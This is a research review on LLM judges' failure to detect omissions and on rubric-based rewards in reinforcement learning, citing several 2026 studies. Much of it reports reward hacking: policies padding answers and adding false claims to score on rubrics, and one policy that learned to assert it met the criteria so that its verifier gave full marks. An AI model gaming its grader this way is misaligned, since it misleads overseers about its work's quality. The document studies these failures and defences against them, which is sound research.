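An evaluator can check a clinical note for omissions against the transcript, which contains the facts the note should include. When a chatbot answers a patient's question, the evaluator has to supply those facts from its own knowledge. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested three language models as judges of whether medical answers were complete. In one dataset, clinicians had marked the omissions. In the other, GPT-4.1 had checked answers against criteria written by clinicians, so those labels partly reflect a model's judgement.

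The researchers measured AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen incomplete answer gets a worse score than a randomly chosen complete one. It ranged from 0.49 to 0.66, where guessing gives 0.5. Clinicians would still have had to review at least 90% of all the answers to catch 90% of the incomplete ones.

When judges and clinicians both rated an answer incomplete, they identified the same core omission in only 24.6% of cases. Their reasons partly overlapped in another 45.2% and were entirely different in 30.2%. GPT-5 Mini, which was also one of the judges, compared the reasons.

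In one case, someone asked about lifting weights during pregnancy. The clinician wanted a warning about weights that could fall on the abdomen. The judge's suggested additions were instead advice on when to stop and on conditions that make exercise unsafe, such as pre-eclampsia. These additions may be reasonable, but an answer revised to include them would still leave out the clinician's warning.

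DeLucia and colleagues also tried listing first. For the dataset in which clinicians had marked omissions, a model wrote a checklist for each question and the judges checked the answer against it, which gave an AUC of 0.50 to 0.51. A list helps only if it contains what matters, and here the model had to decide what mattered without a transcript. Checklists written by clinicians gave an AUC of 0.85 to 0.93 on the other dataset, but the researchers exclude that result because the same checklists had determined which answers counted as complete.

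*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains why compiling the list is the hard part. A reviewer who can judge perfectly whether any word belongs in an answer key can find every wrong entry by checking each one. But to find a missing entry, the reviewer first has to think of it, which the key's author failed to do.

In one experiment, researchers took 240 keys, each a list of words with a shared meaning. They added two wrong words to each key or deleted two right ones, then asked a model to correct it.

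| Reviewer | Extra words caught | Missing words recovered | Words wrongly added per correct key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 70.6% | 10.0% | 1.10 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 86.0% | 14.8% | 1.18 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 86.0% | 37.5% | 5.46 |

The two smaller models caught extra words 6 to 7 times as often as missing ones. The largest model's ratio was 2.3, but it also added far more words that weren't in the reference.

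The difficulty remained when the model could see every candidate. The researchers gave GPT-5.1 a list of 15 words, a simple rule such as "contains a double letter", and a key that supposedly listed the words that fit. The model recovered 63.6% of the missing words but also proposed additions to 54.4% of the correct keys. Subtracting false alarms left a detection rate of 9 percentage points for missing words, which is within the margin of error, and 30 for extra words. The subtraction may understate how well the model detects omissions, since an unnecessary addition to a correct key would not always have matched a deleted word.

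### Whether written reasoning helps

In theory, written reasoning should help most with detecting omissions, because a generative model can list what a response should contain and then check for each item, which a scalar model can't do. The evidence supports a narrower claim, that reasoning helps when the model uses it to check specific items in this way and has a good basis for the list.

In the clinical-notes study, reasoning raised the ordinary judge's result from 0.570 to 0.670, about half of the way to the pipeline's. It added almost nothing (0.635 to 0.649) when the judge had a carefully written prompt about omissions with eight worked examples. It helped most with the optimised prompt, raising the result from 0.546 to 0.669. That prompt already included an instruction to list the facts, but the judge had no room to do so without reasoning. Reasoning also improved the detection of added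 and altered facts, and the gap between those and omissions grew in this test, though with only 20 pairs of that type the size of the change is uncertain.

Reasoning modestly raised average scores on AbsenceBench, by 2.7 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 7.6 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and used about 8,000 extra tokens per document. For the medical answers, DeLucia and colleagues gave the judges worked examples, an instruction to look for omissions and a four-step chain of thought. The judges then flagged many more answers as incomplete, but AUC rose by only about 0.02 on average across the twelve combinations of model, scale and dataset. On one scale, the share of missed omissions that the judge showed no sign of detecting fell from 77.0% to 49.9%. In many of the remaining misses, the judge now detected the omission but dismissed it as unimportant.

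Chen and colleagues' results suggest that reasoning can produce a good list when a stated rule determines what belongs on it. With such a rule for choosing words, reasoning raised the F1 score of GPT-5.1's lists from 0.673 to 0.976. Writing tests for a computer program is harder, because the model has to work out from a description what the program should do. Reasoning raised the score of Claude Opus 4.8's tests from 0.650 to 0.864 but did not improve GPT-5.1's.

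### Evidence on scalar models

All the judges in these experiments were generative, but a scalar model can also learn something about omissions when it is trained on labels about them. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) trained a small scalar model to compare pairs of answers to a question about supplied passages and give the higher score to the one with less missing information. It ordered 70.9% of pairs correctly.

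Wu and colleagues trained a policy using this model as a reward for completeness, alongside rewards for relevance and factual accuracy. Without the completeness reward, the policy's answers became shorter and less complete, although the same scalar model that supplied the reward also measured completeness. A completeness reward needs something to counterbalance it, because without the relevance reward, the policy copied long stretches of the passages and its answers became about three-quarters longer.

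Xu and colleagues cut steps out of mathematical solutions, but this doesn't supply the missing evidence. They made the same kind of cut to every solution and measured how much the scores changed, so they didn't test whether a model preferred a complete solution to an incomplete one.

*MissingBench-Verified* (2026), which offers a loose analogy, tests whether models notice that a photographed object is missing an essential part, such as a kettle's spout. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the hidden state, much as a scalar head does. For one model, such a probe separated edited from original photographs better than the model's immediate answer did (0.89 to 0.94 against 0.82). After reasoning, the model answered correctly for only 29% of the edited photographs. This might mean that a hidden state can contain information about a missing part that the model's answer doesn't reflect. But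 the probe worked from the second layer onwards, so it may have detected traces of the editing rather than the missing part.

No study appears to have tested scalar and generative reward models on the same omissions, so this evidence can't show which type is better at finding them. It does suggest that only listing the expected content requires writing. The pipeline's verdicts on individual facts needed no reasoning, so a scalar model trained to check one fact at a time might work for that step.

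## Training against criteria that leave something out

A list of separate facts helped a judge find omissions in clinical notes, and developers use the same kind of list to train policies. The verifier, a generative model, marks each criterion in a prompt's rubric as met (1) or unmet (0), and a program computes

R = Σ wₖgₖ / Σ wₖ

where wₖ is the weight of criterion k and gₖ is its mark.

Suppose a user asks how to treat a small burn at home. The rubric has three criteria: cool the burn under running water (weight 5), cover it loosely (3) and explain when to see a doctor (2). Response A meets the first two and scores (5 + 3) / 10 = 0.8. Response B meets all three but also wrongly claims that butter speeds healing. No criterion covers butter, so B scores 1.0. Training therefore pushes the policy towards B, even though the verifier applied every criterion correctly.

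A rubric can also penalise faults by giving them negative weights. In one common version of the formula, a response that avoids a fault earns the absolute value of that fault's weight. If the burn rubric had a fourth criterion, "makes a false medical claim", with weight −5, A would score (8 + 5) / 15 = 0.87 and B would score 10 / 15 = 0.67. Even if the rubric's writer anticipates the error, B misses those points only if the verifier identifies the claim about butter as false.

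### Credit for criteria the response doesn't meet

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud and colleagues distinguish verifiers that misapply a rubric from rubrics that omit something. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy on medical and science questions, using either the fairly weak GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the verifier. A panel of three stronger models then scored the same responses against the same rubrics, so any difference between the verifier's scores and the panel's comes from how they applied the rubrics.

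Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria the verifier had just begun to credit. The table shows the share of this new credit, by weight, that all three panel models rejected.

| Verifier | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Larger policies had the same problem. With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier in medicine, the rejected share also rose by about 25 points for policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters. The policy's score on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, peaked at step 200. By step 450, it had lost a quarter of its gain. With the stronger verifier, the score rose for longer and then held steady.

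In just over a third of the cases where the verifier wrongly gave credit, the response met only part of a compound requirement. In the other cases, the verifier treated something implied as if the response had stated it, or accepted a related point in place of the required one. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same.

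In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) tested more directly whether credit depends on the required content. They had GPT-5.5 edit 1,000 responses from training to remove everything that met a particular criterion. GPT-4o-mini still credited 82.0% of the criteria it had credited before the edit, and GPT-5.4-mini still credited 69.8%. When the edits removed only generic statements, the figures were 93.1% and 95.0%. Removing the required content therefore reduced credit more than removing generic statements did, but the judges still gave most of it. In one case, the rubric required the policy to ask where a heart patient lived. The response only noted that guidelines differ between regions, and the judge marked the criterion as met.

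These verifiers share a weakness with the judges that overlooked gaps in clinical notes, but here a policy can learn to exploit it.

### Responses that satisfy the rubric and get worse

A better verifier doesn't help with a fault that no criterion covers. Mahmoud and colleagues compared responses from the medical policy trained with the stronger verifier with those of the original model. Three judge models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't.

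| Quality | Original | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics' weighting may explain this. About 90% of the weight is on presence-based criteria, such as stating a fact or adding a disclaimer, and only 8.6% is on absence-based ones, such as avoiding errors. During training, responses went from satisfying 27.6% of presence-based criteria to 42.5%, but from 51.6% of absence-based criteria to 49.6%. The largest increase was for criteria that require a safety disclaimer, from 25.6% to 60.4%. Responses nearly tripled in length, and the number of incorrect claims also rose. Mahmoud and colleagues note that this is a correlation, since they didn't train a policy on rubrics with a different balance.

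The size of the reversal also depends on what the judges are told. In this experiment, their instructions were to rate conciseness, count false claims and mark down long lists that contain errors. *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used the same instructions and then a different set, and the win rate of one trained policy over the original model rose from 20.7% to 88.6%. The paper doesn't report the win rate under the second set for the standard rubric reward, so it is unclear how much of the preference for the original model would survive a change of instructions.

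### When easy criteria make up for a missed one

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a similar reversal in medical consultations but attributed it to the weighted sum. The researchers trained a Qwen3 policy with 4 billion parameters on medical rubrics and measured its coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench. Coverage is the score on criteria specific to each case. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria, agreed by physicians, for whether the response gets the decision right for the user. A language model graded the responses on both sets of criteria.

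Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The trained policy answered the prompt "My baby has a fever" with more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which requires that the advice to seek care not be buried in text.

The researchers could see this incentive before training. They edited the original model's answers to 300 cases and recorded how the reward changed. Naming a checklist item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase did. A policy can therefore get a higher reward by dropping the most important recommendation and naming one more checklist item.

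To test their explanation, they kept the wording of the criteria and changed only how the verdicts were combined. One version groups related criteria and gives credit for a group only if the response meets all of them. In another, the judge reads the whole list and gives a single score. Their own method, protocol-level rubrics, rewrites each group as one requirement and adds a condition, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels its credit.

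| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, shorter responses | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Groups, original wording | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One score for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Protocol-level rubrics | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Changing the combination recovered roughly a third of the lost appropriateness, and limiting the length recovered almost none. So the weighted sum is part of the cause, but about 17 points of the loss remain even with the best method, and omissions from the rubrics could explain much of that. Grouping can't fully solve the problem, as the burn example shows. If the three criteria formed one group, a response that omitted the running water would score 0 instead of 0.5, but the response recommending butter would still score 1.0. The cancelling conditions are meant for such cases, yet removing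 them lowered appropriateness by only 2.3 points, which is within the variation between runs.

Appropriateness fell less in science (11.2 points) and dialogue (7.1 points), and it rose by 16.0 points in writing. Judging without a rubric again gave mixed results. In medicine, two judges from different model families preferred the original model in 65.7% and 93.6% of pairs. In science, one preferred it in 1.2% of pairs and the other in 90.3%.

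### Remedies and their results

Most proposed remedies change the reward formula or the instructions to the verifier. The table shows results with and without four of these remedies. Each row uses its own measure, so results can be compared only within a row.

| Remedy | Measure | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric dropout | Stronger judge's score, medicine | 28.2 | 30.1 |
| Rubric dropout | Stronger judge's score, science | 50.4 | 57.4 |
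| Protocol-level rubrics | Appropriateness | 26.0 | 36.8 |
| Precision objective | Wins against the original model (%) | 3.1 | 68.0 |
| Evidence checks | Medical accuracy score | 11.8 | 13.0 |

Rubric dropout removes a random part of the criteria at each training step, using the same selection for every response to a prompt. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) reason in *Rubric Dropout* that a trick aimed at one criterion, such as opening every answer with a tidy bulleted summary to satisfy "well-organised", then earns reward only some of the time. Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If two criteria measure the same thing and each has an independent 50% chance of removal, both are removed only 25% of the time. Removing similar criteria together raises this to 50%, and this change improved the results further.

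Dropout slows the decline but doesn't stop it. In science, without dropout, the stronger judge's score fell 21.5 points from its peak, compared with 16.4 points when half the criteria were removed. In medicine, the best scores were almost identical, 31.2 and 31.5, so a developer who stopped training at the peak would have gained little from dropout. Dropout also can't add a criterion the rubric lacks.

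Mahmoud and colleagues offer a way to choose that moment without a panel of judges. They put the rubric in the policy's instructions, sample responses, and measure how much less probable those responses are without the rubric. This gap narrows as the policy learns the rubric's criteria. In all four main runs, it was narrowest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. However, the measure uses responses written to satisfy the rubric, so it probably wouldn't reveal a decline in qualities the rubric omits.

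The precision objective deals with those qualities more directly. A standard rubric reward resembles recall, the share of the required content that a response covers. Ryu and colleagues add precision, the share of its sentences that are both necessary and correct, and combine the two:

F = 2PR / (P + R)

where P is precision and R is the rubric score. (The full formula can also give one of them more weight.) Suppose both burn responses have ten sentences and the claim about butter is the only bad one. Response A has P = 1 and R = 0.8, so F = 0.89. Response B has P = 0.9 and R = 1, so F = 0.95, and B still wins. With three bad sentences, B would drop to 0.82 and lose. The formula discourages padding and frequent errors, but a single dangerous sentence counts no more than a superfluous one.

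The results are nonetheless the strongest of the four. On medical prompts, responses were about 60% shorter than with the standard reward, precision rose from 25.5% to 53.2%, and the rubric score fell only from 35.7% to 32.5%. The judges who chose the winners were told to value correctness and conciseness, which are close to what the new reward measures, so the win rate may overstate the improvement. But the policy still won 84.8% of the time with the other set of judge instructions.

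A simpler reward did nearly as well on this measure. A judge compared each response with one from the original model on coverage, necessity and correctness, and the reward was 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. The policy trained with this reward won 65.4% of comparisons, but its rubric score was lower, at 27.5%.

Requiring the verifier to quote evidence addresses its own errors. *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy that had learned to praise its own answers. Asked for a physics derivation, it wrote that the derivation was present, that the answer was at least 7,000 words long and that it met the rubric criteria. The verifier gave it full marks. The researchers then had the same verifier regrade responses containing such claims, telling it to ignore bare claims and quote supporting text for each content criterion. The policy's average score fell from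 0.830 to 0.422. Checking the quotations and removing credit for empty ones lowered the score only slightly further, to 0.404.

Wang and colleagues used this stricter grading only to evaluate policies, but Fan and Yoon built a check into the training reward. Their judge scores each criterion separately on whether the response satisfies it, whether the required content is present and whether that content is supported, and the reward uses the lowest of the three scores. Removing both these checks and a limit on credit for responses with unsupported claims elsewhere lowered scores by 1.22 points on a medical text benchmark and 2.59 on a dental imaging one. Each setting had only one training run, so differences this small could be due to chance.

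How much harm a flawed reward does can also depend on the policy's starting point. The policy that praised itself had first learned to imitate finished answers from a teacher model that could see the rubric and was told to maximise its score. Another policy learned instead from the teacher's next-word probabilities on the policy's own attempts. After both were trained with the same verifier, 75.2% of the first policy's responses contained suspicious claims, compared with 1.7% of the second's, and regrading barely changed the second policy's score.

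### Over-optimising a scalar score

Policies exploited learned scores before rubric rewards became common. In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton trained policies against a learned reward model and measured the results with a separate "gold" model that stood in for true quality. According to *RubricArmor* (2026), they found that optimising the learned score beyond a certain point lowers the gold score. Yang and colleagues saw the same pattern with rubrics. In medicine, the stronger judge's score peaked around step 240 and then fell, while the training verifier's score kept rising to 72%.

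*Chasing the Tail* (2025) traces over-optimisation to errors among the responses with the highest rewards. Training moves the policy towards those responses, so a reward model that ranks poor and average responses correctly can still fail if it can't distinguish a good response from an excellent one. Short rubrics are prone to this, since every response that meets all the criteria gets 1.0. In the run where the policy praised itself, all eight responses to a prompt received full marks in 41.2% of groups, so the rubric score provided no training signal for those groups.

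A rubric reward gives zero weight to any quality its criteria don't mention, while a scalar model trained on preferences gives that quality whatever weight it learned from the data. If raters disliked false claims about burns, the scalar model may have learned to penalize them without a written rule. It may also have learned to reward length. Neither kind of reward is safe by design, and only experiments can show which one leaves out more.

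In the few experiments that compare the two, policies trained with rubrics did better than policies trained with scalar reward models. *Open Rubric System* (2026) kept the policy and the training data fixed and replaced a scalar reward model with a 235-billion-parameter generative model that scored responses using rubrics. The improvement was modest when the generative model scored responses one at a time and clearly larger when it compared them in pairs, so much of the benefit came from the pairwise comparison. The size of the judge may account for some of the rest.

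In *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026), a method that updates the rubric as the policy changes beat a scalar Skywork model by 9.5 points on average. It beat fixed rubrics written by an 8-billion-parameter model by only 2.9 points, so most of its lead over the scalar model apparently comes from using rubrics at all. These averages don't show which qualities each reward neglected. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) is less relevant here because its rubric-free rewards come from a prompted judge, not from a scalar reward model.

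The choice between a scalar model and a rubric can also depend on how much data is available. *Chasing the Tail* found that adding 5,000 responses from other models didn't help a Bradley-Terry model guide the current policy. It notes that the scalar models that did benefit from such data used far more of it. A rubric can express a general principle drawn from little data, which is useful in fields such as medicine where large datasets are scarce.

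*Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (2026) combined rubric rewards with a reward for overall preference and got significantly better results than with either alone. Its method of balancing the two rewards worked better than simply adding them.

### Finding and repairing the missing part

Explicit criteria make some omissions easier to find. Anyone can read a rubric and count what it rewards, which is how Mahmoud and colleagues discovered how little weight depended on correctness or restraint. With a scalar model, a developer can delete a sentence and see whether the score changes, but has no list to read. Even with a list, someone has to think of what is missing, and the experiments with incomplete word lists showed how hard that is. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) tests generated rubrics on questions where the honest answer is that the evidence is insufficient, a possibility that is easy to forget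 when listing what a good answer should contain.

Fixing a rubric takes more than adding criteria to it. Ryu and colleagues added two criteria to every rubric, one requiring every part of the response to be necessary and the other requiring every claim to be correct. The trained policy won 4.3% of comparisons with the original model, against 3.1% without the additions. Giving more weight to existing criteria about faults raised the figure only to 8.5%.

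When the researchers had a judge apply the same two requirements to each sentence and combined the result with the rubric score using the formula for F, the policy's win rate was 44.0%. The likely reason is that sentence-level scoring raises the score with each superfluous sentence cut, whereas a long response judged as a whole still fails "every part is needed" after losing one of ten superfluous paragraphs. Their full method, which has a better way of deciding which sentences are necessary, reached 68.0%.

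Clearer wording may not be enough either. In Fan and Yoon's method, a model revises unclear criteria during training, keeping a revision only if it brings verdicts closer to a reference panel's without changing the requirement. The full method raised a small policy's medical accuracy score from 8.83 to 13.02. When they restarted from the untrained policy and used the finished rubric throughout, the score reached only 9.04, below the 10.56 from ordinary training with a fixed rubric. Fan and Yoon suggest that the revisions work because they follow the policy's changing errors. If so, a developer has to keep examining what the policy writes instead of repairing a rubric once and reusing it.
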